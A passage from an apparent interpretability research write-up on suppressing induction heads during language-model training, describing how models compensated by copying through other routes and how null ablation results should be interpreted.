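If performance stays the same after an intervention, the property may be irrelevant, or the model may have found another way to do the task. Şahin and colleagues saw the latter in earlier attempts to suppress copying. In one, they penalised the attention pattern that defines an induction head. The pattern weakened, but the models still learned to copy by reading the same information from a neighbouring position. A researcher who measured only the pattern would have concluded that copying doesn't need anything like an induction head.

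In another attempt, whenever a head in a 160-million-parameter model began to act as an induction head, they reset its weights to random values. The model ended up with about three times as many induction heads as usual. Copying still helped the model predict the training text, so it kept relearning how to copy.

A null result is therefore informative only if the intervention removed the function itself, not just the usual sign of it. Copying accuracy fell under the successful method, which suggests that the method weakened the function. But at the end of training, the suppressed 1-billion-parameter model still repeated random sequences about a third as accurately as the ordinary one. A stricter version of the method cut copying by 89%. It did worse than ordinary training on most of the standard tasks that showed a clear difference, but better on most of them when the answer was missing from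 the examples.

An ability may survive the loss of a function because something else supports it. Function-vector heads still developed in the models with suppressed copying, and the tasks still depended on them. This supports the conclusion that strong induction heads aren't necessary, but it doesn't show that they contribute nothing in an ordinary model. Researchers could test this by removing both kinds of head from an ordinary model, separately and together. If removing both lowers performance by much more than the sum of the two separate drops, each kind probably compensates for the loss of the other.

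Compensation may also vary with size. A large model might have several heads that do the same job, while a small one has only one. Removing one head would then harm only the small model, even if the mechanism is equally important in both. Researchers comparing a matched pair should therefore remove more and more of the relevant heads from each model and measure performance at each step.
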